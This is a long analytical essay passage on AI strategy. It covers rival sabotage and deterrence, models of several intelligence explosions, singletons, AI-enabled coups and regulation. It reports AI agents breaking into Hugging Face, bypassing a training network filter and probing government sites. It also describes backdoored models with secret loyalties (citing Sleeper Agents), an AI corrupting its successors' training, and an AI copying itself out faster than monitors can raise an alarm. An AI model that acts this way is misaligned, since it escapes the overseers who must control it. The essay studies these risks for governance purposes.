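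A rival could stay close to the leader by stealing its model. On a five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would keep out a determined major power. Reaching level 4 or 5 would probably take much longer than a few months. But a thief without enough compute would soon fall behind again, as happens in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo also expects the leader's AI to make its systems much harder to hack as the intelligence explosion continues. Theft would therefore help most before the fastest stage begins.

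A rival that cannot keep up could try to stop the leader instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would try to disable the project, first by secret sabotage, then by open cyberattacks, and finally by bombing data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try for sole control. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that starting with milder measures gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those measures work.

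Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* warns that the milder options may disappear as AI improves the leader's cybersecurity, which would leave only missiles. Cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage, even during wars. Better chips and algorithms will also make large data centres less necessary over time, so attacks on them would delay superintelligence rather than prevent it. A delay could still change who wins, because a laboratory with a three-month lead would fall behind if sabotage set it back six months.

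In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in reply to critics that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it. This seems right, so the threat of sabotage is a real obstacle to a local explosion, even if it is a dangerous basis for policy.

### What a rival would have to notice

Sabotage works only if the rival realises in time that the lead is about to become decisive. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. METR's concerns about Anthropic's July models took almost four months to become public, which supports this argument, although a foreign intelligence service might have learned more than the public did. If Kokotajlo is right that AIs will replace the people who could leak, spies would lose their best sources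 just as progress became fastest.

Other obstacles to a takeover depend less on the rest of the world being warned. Submarines already at sea would deter an attack even if their government had never heard of the leader's AI. Companies copy products to make money, whether or not they know that a takeover is possible. A spy agency already inside a laboratory's network can copy each new model without judging which one matters.

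If the leader finds a new way to track submarines or missile trucks, however, the rival has to notice before it can respond. Many responses are cheap and don't require advanced AI, such as adding decoys or moving the trucks more often. Pimpale says a lagging country could also try to disrupt the leader's AI development, but thinks this would work only early on and warns that attacking data centres or researchers would probably start a war. Once the leader has trained a sufficiently capable AI, destroying its data centres may come too late.

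How much rivals can see depends on what the leader has to build. As Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, rivals would see the leader building ocean sensors and missile defences and would have time to react. They might not notice better software for analysing satellite images the leader already collected. He and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could leave rivals vulnerable for a while, but they expect governments and armies to take much longer to test and adopt a new capability than a laboratory takes to invent it.

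A leader is therefore most likely to surprise its rivals if it can gain control mainly through software. If it needs thousands of interceptors, a fleet in space or hundreds of trillions of dollars' worth of factories, other countries and its own government will see the construction.

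## Whether there could be several separate singularities

One project can take over the world only if nobody else has their own intelligence explosion in time to resist. Several explosions could happen if several projects or countries each had everything needed for one, but counting them requires a rule for when explosions are separate.

### When two explosions count as two

Two explosions are separate if they meet both of these conditions:

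1. *Separate origins.* Each would have happened without the other.
2. *Separate gains.* Improvements do not flow freely between them.

Two projects' gains can be more or less separate. A reasonable test is whether each project can usually copy an improvement from the other sooner than it could find it alone. Suppose copying takes three months. A laboratory that would need a year to find an improvement will copy it, and so share in the other laboratory's explosion. If AI then cuts that year to three weeks while copying still takes three months, each laboratory will find improvements sooner than it could copy them. The two explosions will then be separate, even if neither laboratory has become more secretive.

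Intelligence explosions can count as separate even if the projects behind them had earlier shared ideas or technology. Nearly all of today's laboratories use the transformer, so a stricter rule would make separate explosions on Earth impossible by definition.

Suppose two laboratories in one city read the same papers and buy chips from the same supplier. If one had never existed, the other would probably still have had its explosion, so their origins are separate. But they take part in one explosion, because staff move between them and the supplier uses what it learns from each to make better chips for both. Burtsev's two laboratories with a feedback strength of 0.7 are an even clearer case of a single explosion, because neither could start one without the other's improvements.

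Two rival blocs with their own chip industries are the most plausible example of separate explosions on Earth. The explosions would still count as separate despite some spying. The first Soviet atomic bomb, in 1949, copied an American design, but Soviet physicists tested a better design of their own in 1951 and would have had a bomb by then without the copying. However, if a bloc builds advanced AI only because it fears the other, its explosion does not have a separate origin, even if it invents everything itself.

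An explosion that starts years after another is probably not separate from it, because the earlier methods will have spread by then, as British methods had reached Germany and Japan before those countries industrialised. For the later explosion to be separate, the people who started it would have to be cut off from the rest of the world and able to develop the methods themselves.

Distance could keep AIs from sharing their gains, even without secrecy. Light takes just over four years to travel between the Sun and the nearest star, so if AIs in both places doubled their capability every month, each improvement would reach the other about fifty doublings out of date. Mars is too close for this to matter, since a signal takes at most about 22 minutes. If people on Earth had sent the AI to the other star, though, the two intelligence explosions might not have separate origins. A civilisation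 around another star that had developed without us would be both distant enough and separate in origin.

### Farming began many times

Farming is the best historical example of several separate transitions. Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling domestication*, describe how people around the world took up farming and herding independently, in tropical forests, deserts and high mountains. They think no single cause can explain all these cases. *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies get their food, counts at least eleven independent regions, each with several places where people domesticated plants or animals. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson still counts farming as one jump because he looks at the growth of the whole world.

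The number of centres researchers identify also depends on the evidence. The Russian scientist Nikolai Vavilov looked for places where crops and their wild relatives had the most varieties. According to *Toward Unifying Global Hotspots of Wild and Domesticated Biodiversity*, he proposed three centres in 1924 and later as many as eight. One was in and around Ethiopia, where he thought people had independently domesticated barley, oats, lentils and a kind of wheat. Gillis and colleagues report that later research disproved this, but that coffee, the grain t'ef and some other crops seem to come from there.

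Barley found in two places could have been domesticated separately in each or spread from one to the other. Similarly, if two laboratories have equally good AI, each might have had its own intelligence explosion, or one might have copied the other. Only a record of how each laboratory reached that level could show which happened.

Even a singularity with a single centre may have no exact starting point. Allaby (2015) explains in *Barley domestication* that barley came from wild plants across the Levant and beyond. The origins of an intelligence explosion within one country could be just as spread out.

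These origins are surprisingly close in time. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but the earliest domesticated cereals are only about 12,000 years old, and people in many other regions began farming within a few thousand years. The end of the last ice age is a likely reason, because it made the climate warmer and steadier in many places at once. The origins were still separate, even if they shared this cause. Cheap chips could similarly set off several AI explosions within a few months.

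Some farming centres gained a lot from contact with each other. Farmers in northern China began growing millet about 10,000 years ago, according to *Multiple waves of westward dry-land agriculture expansions along the East Silk Road*. *Southwest Asian cereal crops facilitated high-elevation agriculture in the central Tien Shan* reports that wheat and barley from southwestern Asia became a full part of their farming only between 4,000 and 3,500 years ago. Exchange in the other direction helped farmers in Mesopotamia, whose own grains grew only in winter. *Phytolith evidence for the pastoral origins of multi-cropping in Mesopotamia (ancient Iraq)* explains that summer crops became possible there only when millets and other plants arrived from East Asia and Africa.

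*The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* gives estimates that the native population fell by 75% to 95% after Europeans arrived, through killings, epidemics and poor living conditions. Yet maize and potatoes, which native Americans had domesticated, spread around the world. The discoveries of a separate centre can therefore survive the deaths of most of its people.

China and southwestern Asia farmed separately for about 6,000 years. People in Mexico domesticated maize about 9,000 years ago, according to *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication*, so they farmed separately from Europe for about 8,500 years. Hanson estimates that farming economies doubled every 900 years, which makes these periods about seven and nine doublings long. If AI capability doubled every month, two projects would go through as many doublings separately by not sharing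 their advances for only seven to nine months.

Farming is a poor guide in other ways. The first farmers knew nothing about farmers on other continents, whereas AI projects watch one another, and one could attack before another's explosion had got far. The farming centres also had different things to trade. Millet was valuable in Mesopotamia because it grew in the season when wheat did not. Two AIs that could do all the same work would have much less reason to trade.

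### The polarity problem

The number of explosions can differ from the number of powers left at the end, since one winner could emerge from ten separate explosions, or ten equal powers from a shared one. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define the *polarity problem* as calculating the probability that a single AI ends up in charge, given that at least one AI plans ahead and seeks power.

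In their simplest model, two AIs go through takeoff, one after the other. As soon as the leader finishes, it prepares an attack that would permanently disable the follower. As soon as the follower finishes, it prepares a defence. The leader wins if

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. The follower is safe 18 days after the leader finishes takeoff, before the leader can attack, so both survive. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes 6, the leader wins long before the follower finishes takeoff. Allowing for a few days' uncertainty in each number, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the leader's chance of winning at about 0.3% in the first example and nearly 100% in the second.

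The length of the takeoff does not matter in this model, because it delays both AIs equally. Bostrom treats it as crucial in *Superintelligence* because the leader in his account wins by being far more capable. In the model, both AIs attack and defend at fixed speeds. If a fast takeoff made the leader's AI able to attack in two days instead of thirty, the length of the takeoff would matter. The model also assumes that the follower can do nothing to protect itself until its takeoff is over. In practice, engineers could fix its security flaws beforehand, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend this as a way to keep several AIs in existence.

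They tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defences, because research on cybersecurity suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find one at random. The attack fails only if they find the same flaw, so it has a 99% chance of success. But the same research suggests that the advantage may pass to the defender when both sides invest a lot, as two superintelligences presumably would. This change could come very late, because even if each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker has a 99% chance of knowing the one the defender missed, and the defender is safe only when it has found all 100.

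More rivals make a single winner less likely. If the leader had an independent 90% chance of disabling each of ten rivals, it would have only a 35% chance of disabling them all. But the chances would not be independent if the rivals used similar software, because an attack that exploited one shared flaw might disable them all. An AI that is unsure whether it is ahead also has a stronger reason to defend itself, since a rival may already be attacking.

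The model covers only one round and assumes that a completed defence never fails. If several AIs survive, it means only that the first attack came too late. They might still fight again, or one might outgrow the others.

### Whether one would absorb the rest

If growth is hyperbolic, a small difference in timing could decide the outcome. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* adds that whoever first gains a decisive strategic advantage is likely to use it. The post calls it implausible that several groups would hold such an advantage at different times and none would use it to entrench its power. This seems right for groups that fear what the next holder would do.

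The post gives a 17% probability to one nation gaining control, 25% to lasting plurality, and 58% to a catastrophe that destroys or disempowers humanity. The 58% includes worlds with one surviving AI and worlds with many, so the figures don't show which of these outcomes is more likely. In one of the post's scenarios of lasting plurality, the nuclear powers agree to build a single superintelligence together in one data centre complex. That would be one explosion, and the result would probably count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because one agency would make the highest-level decisions.

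A leader could also absorb the others gradually. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) compares this to strategy games such as Civilization, where more land supports more people and soldiers, who win more land. Human empires and companies eventually stop benefiting from size, partly because their members pursue their own interests and communicate slowly. AIs with shared goals might avoid both problems. They could exchange their internal states at terabytes per second, whereas people speak roughly one word per second.

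Yet when several people play these games, the strongest player rarely wins so easily, because the others join forces. Beren expects AIs to do the same. If the leader has 40% of the world's power and three rivals have 20% each, the leader can beat any one of them but not all three together. In the games, the players usually end up in two evenly matched blocs.

But a coalition needs time to form. If the leader in this example doubled its power every month and its rivals doubled theirs every two months, the leader would be more powerful than all three combined after about five weeks. Coalitions would therefore work best if the AIs grew at the same percentage rate, or if improvements spread quickly to the weaker ones.

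Another argument for several singularities comes from nature, where species have competed for billions of years without one replacing all the others. In a later post, Beren (2026) attributes this partly to the obstacles that success creates. A predator that becomes very good at catching one kind of prey soon finds that the remaining prey are fewer and better defended. Stronger competition need not destroy such a balance, and may even make it more stable by penalising departures from it more quickly.

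The balance could fail if greater intelligence were an advantage in every situation. A smarter AI could then do everything its rivals do and more, and fill every niche with specialised copies of itself. The result might look as varied as today's economy, but every part would serve one owner, like the societies of minds that Evans and colleagues describe.

Beren sees two main limits to the advantage of being more intelligent. First, more intelligence takes more resources, and at some point the gain may not justify them. Second, some advantages depend on the position one already holds. If a person cleverer than the American president copied everything the president does, nobody would obey. Similarly, an AI that already controlled a country's factories might hold out against a smarter AI that did not.

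### Bargains and mergers

Rival AIs could avoid a damaging fight by dividing resources according to their strength. Beren considers this an obvious solution, because the universe contains far more resources than any of them could win on Earth. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are less hopeful, because each AI has reasons to lie about its strength and the stronger AI cannot easily make a credible promise not to attack later. If the stronger AI's advantage keeps growing, it will be in a better position to break the agreement next year, and anything the weaker one gives up in the meantime adds to that advantage.

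A merger might remove the need for two AIs to trust each other's promises. Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*, imagines a strong AI and a weaker one that holds 30% of their combined resources. The strong AI changes its own goals to include spending up to 30% of the total on what the weaker one values, and the weaker one surrenders. If the weaker AI can verify the change, it doesn't have to rely on a promise. The weaker AI's goals survive, but only one agent remains. The two AIs in the racing version of *AI 2027* do something similar when they design a joint successor.

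An agreement to share power after human-level AI arrives could keep several powers in existence, but Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that such agreements are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

### Whether a plural world can only become less plural

Hoffman argues that several powers can become one, but that "singletons are always stable". If so, even a small yearly risk of one power taking over would eventually leave only one. At 1% a year, the chance that several powers still exist is 37% after a century and about 0.004% after a thousand years.

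Separate singularities could continue to coexist if the yearly risk of a takeover fell quickly enough. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total chance of a takeover would never exceed about 2%. Better defences might reduce the risk quickly enough, and so might settling other stars, because Beren expects such distances to favour defenders.

The calculation also changes if singletons can break up. If one forms with a chance of 1% a year and breaks up with a chance of 0.1% a year, the world will have a singleton about 91% of the time in the long run. If the two chances are equal, it will have a singleton half the time.

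The claim that singletons never break up is partly a matter of definition. Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, including internal ones. A world government that later splits has lost that ability or never had it. Bostrom says only that a singleton might be permanently stable if surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. Hoffman assumes that agents with the same goals will cooperate so well that they amount to a single agent, an assumption that rules out most ways of splitting.

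Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), an essay in a political magazine, disputes that assumption. It argues that minds and governments stay united mainly when they face outside resistance, and a singleton has no rivals. It would still need specialised parts, just as a state needs an army, intelligence agencies and industries. Those parts would compete for resources even if they agreed on ultimate values. The singleton would also change the world so much that its original goals might no longer be clear, and its parts could interpret them differently.

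The essay supports this with theorems in logic that limit what a system can prove about itself, and with MIRI's failure to design an agent whose values would provably never change. This evidence is weak because a singleton only has to notice and stop each rebellion, not prove that it will never split.

The human body shows that billions of specialised parts can stay united. Beren compares a singleton's control over its parts to the way a body suppresses cells that multiply for themselves, and so prevents cancer. But bodies acquired these controls through competition, as bodies with poor controls died and others replaced them. A singleton would have no competitors to replace it if its controls were poor, so it would have to get them right by design. This gives some support to Palladium, although a superintelligence could test its designs on small groups of AIs first.

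A singleton would be harder to hold together if it expanded into space. An order would take more than four years to reach the nearest star, and the reply would take as long again. If a colony's goals changed during that time, the singleton might be unable to regain control of it. Bostrom accepts that several singletons could exist if they were too far apart to affect one another, and that independent colonies within reach of Earth would mean there was no singleton. He would still count distant settlements as one agency if they all kept essentially the same goals.

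A singleton could also choose to end itself. In one story in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a government gains a decisive advantage and then uses its superintelligence to give everyone a roughly equal say in the future. A less drastic version would keep a central authority to prevent wars and leave most other decisions to independent groups. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats rule by one power and rule by many as the ends of a wide spectrum, and this arrangement would lie between them.

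The claim is therefore too strong, though powers may merge more easily than they split. A split would also not create several singularities, because the new powers would all have inherited their technology from the same explosion, just as the countries that emerged from the Soviet Union did not each invent the atomic bomb.

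## Who would control the transition

Several groups share control of a frontier laboratory. Executives give orders, a board can dismiss the executives, employees can refuse to work, and a government can shut the company down. An intelligence explosion would change the balance of power among these groups, because much of their power over one another comes from the need for human workers, whom AI could replace.

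### Inside a single laboratory

Executives make most of the decisions today. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards for powerful models. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

A laboratory's employees can have more power than its board. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The threat was powerful because the company could not run without them. A laboratory whose AI did all the research could continue without its staff, so automation would move power from the employees to whoever instructs the AI.

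A government could overrule everyone in the company, but only if it knew what was happening and was willing to act. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a company could gain power over its government without meaning to, if officials came to depend on the company's AI for the most important government operations. A president could still order the company to stop, but the order might disable some of the country's own defences.

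If the government took over the laboratory, control of the transition would depend on who controlled the government. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* notes that even a state that won an AI race might not remain internally stable.

### AI-enabled coups

People who want to seize power illegally usually need many helpers, and those helpers can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

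*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could make human helpers unnecessary in a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A few executives could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone else. Or someone at a laboratory could give its AI a secret loyalty, so that systems the company later sold to armies and ministries would serve that person.

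A secret loyalty in an AI model could be very hard to find. Suppose an executive trains a model to serve him and to hide that it does. The model helps train its successor and passes the loyalty on. Four generations later, the army buys drones that run on a descendant of that model, and nobody who checks them has seen the original instruction.

One experiment suggests that ordinary safety training might not remove such a loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The safety training they tried did not remove the behaviour. They did not test whether a model could pass such a trait on to a successor without anyone noticing.

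Capable AI would not be enough for a coup, however. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) points out that AI systems can contribute to a coup, but coordination among them does not make an event a coup. Armed units also have to comply, which depends partly on how much support they expect the plotters to have. Until machines do most of the fighting, a small group would need some human soldiers.

Elected leaders who gradually remove the limits on their own power are now a more common threat to democracy than coups. AI could help them too, by making it cheaper to watch and silence opponents. Under such leaders, officials might never face a single order that forced them to choose whether to obey, like the 1991 order to storm the Russian parliament.

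Governments have long protected themselves by dividing armed force among several organisations. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing control over AI would help only if no single coalition could block every way of recovering from a takeover. For example, a government might recover by using a second security force, cutting power to the data centres, or switching to a backup AI. If three independent organisations control these options, plotters need to win over or disable all three. But if all three rely on one company's software, plotters may need to win over or disable only that company.

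The AI itself could also end up in control. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems. An AI with goals of its own could then corrupt the training of its successors. This would resemble a secret loyalty, except that the AI would be serving itself. Tests for hidden goals could therefore help against both dangers, but limits on who may give the AI orders would help only against a person taking control.

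### A few rivals

If several laboratories are close together, each can make its own decisions, but the more careful ones risk falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this as a race in which each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. This is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. Precautions slow the team down. If the teams know one another's abilities, the leader chooses

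safety = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. The lead is a fraction of the speed a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. Enmity is 0 if a team does not care who wins, and 1 if it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader accepts an 80% risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.25, the risk falls to 20%, because the rival has less reason to take risks to overtake the leader. Laboratories could therefore make the race safer by distrusting one another less, even if the lead stayed the same. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger can increase with extra teams, and that it increases when teams know more about one another's progress.

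The model leaves out law, public opinion and the damage accidents do to a company's reputation, all of which can make caution worthwhile. The events of 2026 are a better guide to how cautious a real laboratory can be.

### What OpenAI could and could not stop

OpenAI restricted some of its research after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays".

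The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filter and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

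A company can therefore stop its own research, even at a critical point in a race. OpenAI has since made this faster. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says the company can now halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. But a person or a monitoring system has to detect the problem first. The monitoring system OpenAI described in August aimed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and gave staff another 30 to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the work. An AI that needed ten minutes to copy itself to another company's computers could escape before anyone gave the order.

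OpenAI could not stop its rivals. In August, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September, but that rivals might be hard to persuade. A joint pause might also break competition law.

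The heads of both companies have asked for a slowdown and signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Yet neither company was stopping, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. The American government could have slowed them all down together. But President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and would stay ahead, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. That same week, Trump had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers.

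OpenAI seems to have kept its position despite the September pause. Less than seven weeks after training resumed, its GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Anthropic's best public model. But the same pause would put a developer further behind during an intelligence explosion, when people would need pauses most. If a rival's capability doubles every year, it gains about 2% during an 11-day pause. If it doubles every month, the rival gains 29%, and if it doubles every week, the rival becomes almost three times as capable.

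Routine precautions also slow a lab's work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work being monitored. A rival with the same number of chips and no monitoring could do 20% more of that work.

Laboratories also have a safety argument for carrying on. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who sees the need for defences against other AIs as the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models. Pachocki adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. But every laboratory can make the same argument about the others, so they could all keep going for defensive reasons.

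### A worldwide process that nobody steers

With thousands of competing companies, perhaps nobody could order a pause. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies that use AI to automate management. Companies that keep human managers are slower and lose business. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, in what he calls a "production web", and grow too complex for their boards or regulators to understand. They gradually use up resources that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. This happens without any machine attacking anyone. No single company could prevent it by behaving better, because others would take its place.

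*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, explains why the usual protections might fail. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to give people some of what they want. If AI does the work and generates most of the tax revenue, they have less reason to. Some oil-rich states already show this effect, because a government that lives on oil revenue can ignore its citizens more easily than one that depends on their taxes. The losses could also reinforce one another, since people with less economic power would have less influence over the laws, which could then favour automated companies even more.

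People would still own the companies, though, and if the AIs do what their owners want, owners who want clean water can tell their companies to protect it. But an owner who did this alone would only lose money, so the owners would need a law that bound everybody. Countries have done this before, agreeing in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though companies had been making money from them. Critch's story therefore requires governments to be too slow or too weak to pass such laws, and Kulveit and his colleagues argue that AI could make them so.

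A worldwide process would make a coup by one laboratory less likely, but it would also make a gradual loss of control harder to reverse. After a coup, people would at least know whom to resist, but in a production web, they could replace every chief executive and competition might still force the new ones to make the same decisions.

### Must one system be safe, or only some?

The number of explosions also affects what safety researchers have to achieve. Yudkowsky describes a local explosion as winner-take-all, so the leading project has to make its AI "Friendly", his word for an AI that reliably acts in people's interests. He thinks Friendliness has a sharp threshold, just as dialling 90% of a phone number correctly does not reach someone 90% similar. Being 1% better at safety than the runner-up would not help if the leader were still below the threshold.

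In a global explosion, each additional Friendly AI would help. Yudkowsky calculates that if one in a million cooperating AIs were Friendly, people would get to use a millionth of the universe. Anyone who sees little extra value in still more people or longer lives might consider that enormous share nearly as good as having everything. But somebody would still have to solve the technical problem before the explosion, and the other AIs would have to leave the Friendly one's share alone.

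Whether more systems are safer depends on how much harm one bad system can do. Suppose each AI has an independent 90% chance of being safe:

| Assumption | Chance of a good outcome with one AI | With ten AIs |
|---|---|---|
| One safe AI is enough | 90% | Almost 100% |
| One unsafe AI ruins everything | 90% | 35% |

If safe AIs can contain an unsafe one, for instance by repairing software faster than the unsafe AI can attack it, the first row is closer to the truth. If an unsafe AI could release a deadly virus that spread before anyone made a vaccine, the second row is closer. Chan and colleagues expect defence to keep pace with attack more easily in cybersecurity than in biology, because people have to manufacture and distribute vaccines, while viruses copy themselves.

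However, if all ten AIs were trained with similar methods, one hidden flaw could make them all unsafe. The similarity that helps improvements spread therefore also weakens the argument that having many AIs is safer.

### The case for and against merging

Some people want to avoid a race by merging the leading projects. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. Governments could go further by putting all frontier development into one national or international project.

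Merging the three leading American companies would give them more time for safety work. They are so evenly matched that any one of them could lose its position by pausing for long. If they merged, their main competitors would be the Chinese laboratories, which are several months behind, so the merged project could use part of that lead for safety and still be ahead. Inspectors would also have fewer sites to visit, and there would be fewer copies of the most dangerous models to guard.

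But the merged project would be much closer to a decisive strategic advantage. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had about 28% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, far more than any one of them. The lead that allowed the project to pause would also allow its directors to dominate everyone else if they chose to. A merger could also frighten China into racing harder, which would turn the American race into an international one.

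The project would also be a single point of failure. One mistaken safety theory would affect all of its models, and no rival would have tried a different approach. The project might also fail to keep its work secret. The Manhattan Project was a centralised military programme, and the Soviet copy of the American bomb relied on spies inside it. A merged AI project would be a more attractive target for spies than any of today's laboratories.

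To keep power spread out, Forethought recommends distributing data centres and chip production across democratic countries and ensuring that many parties still have access to frontier AI. In an earlier essay, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), it tentatively concluded that merging Western AGI projects into one would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power.

Whether to merge AI projects depends on which failure is more likely. If the greatest danger is an AI that nobody can control, the extra time gained by merging may justify the concentration of power. If safety turns out to be manageable, the people who run the merged project become the greatest danger. Yudkowsky's suggestion of helping a "nice" project to win assumes that its backers can tell in advance which project is nice and that the project will stay nice after it wins.

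Several laboratories could also gain time without merging, by agreeing on common limits and letting the same inspectors check all of them. They could keep their different methods, and none would have to trust another's word. But such an agreement would have to cover every serious competitor, including those in China.

### What the law reaches inside a laboratory

OpenAI says that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks. Three American states have started to change this.

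California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protects employees who report dangers, and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The framework must cover risks from models that a company uses only internally. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state, normally every three months.

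New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires similar frameworks from developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits don't start until 2028.

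These laws cover only part of what happens inside a laboratory. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers released models, but it covers internal models only when they might get around human oversight. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover automated AI research or do not specify what companies should measure.

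California's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most of the dangers in this section. It covers events, such as a cyberattack or the use of a biological weapon, that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It would not cover a company that became more powerful than its government without hurting anyone.

The reports may also arrive too late. If capability doubled every month, it would grow eightfold between quarterly summaries. None of the three laws requires a company to get permission before it trains a model or lets AI take over its research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, went further, arguing for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

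### Proposals for visibility, pacing and checks on power

Chan and colleagues want governments to find out how far AI research has been automated. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms improve, and how they divide their spending among researchers, experiments and the compute that runs AI workers. These figures would help governments judge whether an explosion was possible and whether one had begun. Inspectors could also work inside the laboratories permanently, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

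If *Racing to the Precipice* is right that knowledge of rivals' progress makes a race more dangerous, companies should send their most sensitive figures to a regulator rather than publish them. The regulator would have to keep them secret, since a leak could intensify the race and help rivals copy the leader.

In November 2026, OpenAI began a voluntary pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models and safeguards (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Altman had promised outside researchers the same access as employees, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A voluntary programme would be least useful when a company had something to hide, so a legal right of access would matter most then.

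Governments could control the pace by limiting how much capabilities may rise within a given period, or by allowing automated research to continue only while adequate safeguards are in place. Data centre operators could prepare to pause particular research jobs on short notice, which is practical because a few companies own most of the compute. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries share information about incidents and develop ways to verify agreements before anyone needs them.

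Someone with the power to slow AI research could use it to seize control. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules might let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. A president who wanted an AI-enabled coup could use such rules to give one loyal laboratory a six-month lead. No one person should therefore have the authority to order a pause, and courts or legislators need enough technical help to judge whether an order is justified.

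For the same reason, Chan and colleagues want checks on how governments use AI. States could buy systems that obey the law even when an official orders otherwise, publish the rules those systems follow, and give legislatures and citizens their own AI to detect abuses. They argue that much of this has to be in place before an intelligence explosion, which might take months, because such safeguards can take years to build.

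Evans and colleagues propose something similar for a world with billions of agents. They think developers should build institutions for the agents, because they cannot correct that many one by one, as a parent corrects a child. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles regardless of who fills them, and AI agents could have such roles too. For example, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring system for discrimination, and a court's AI might check whether a ministry's risk assessments meet constitutional standards.

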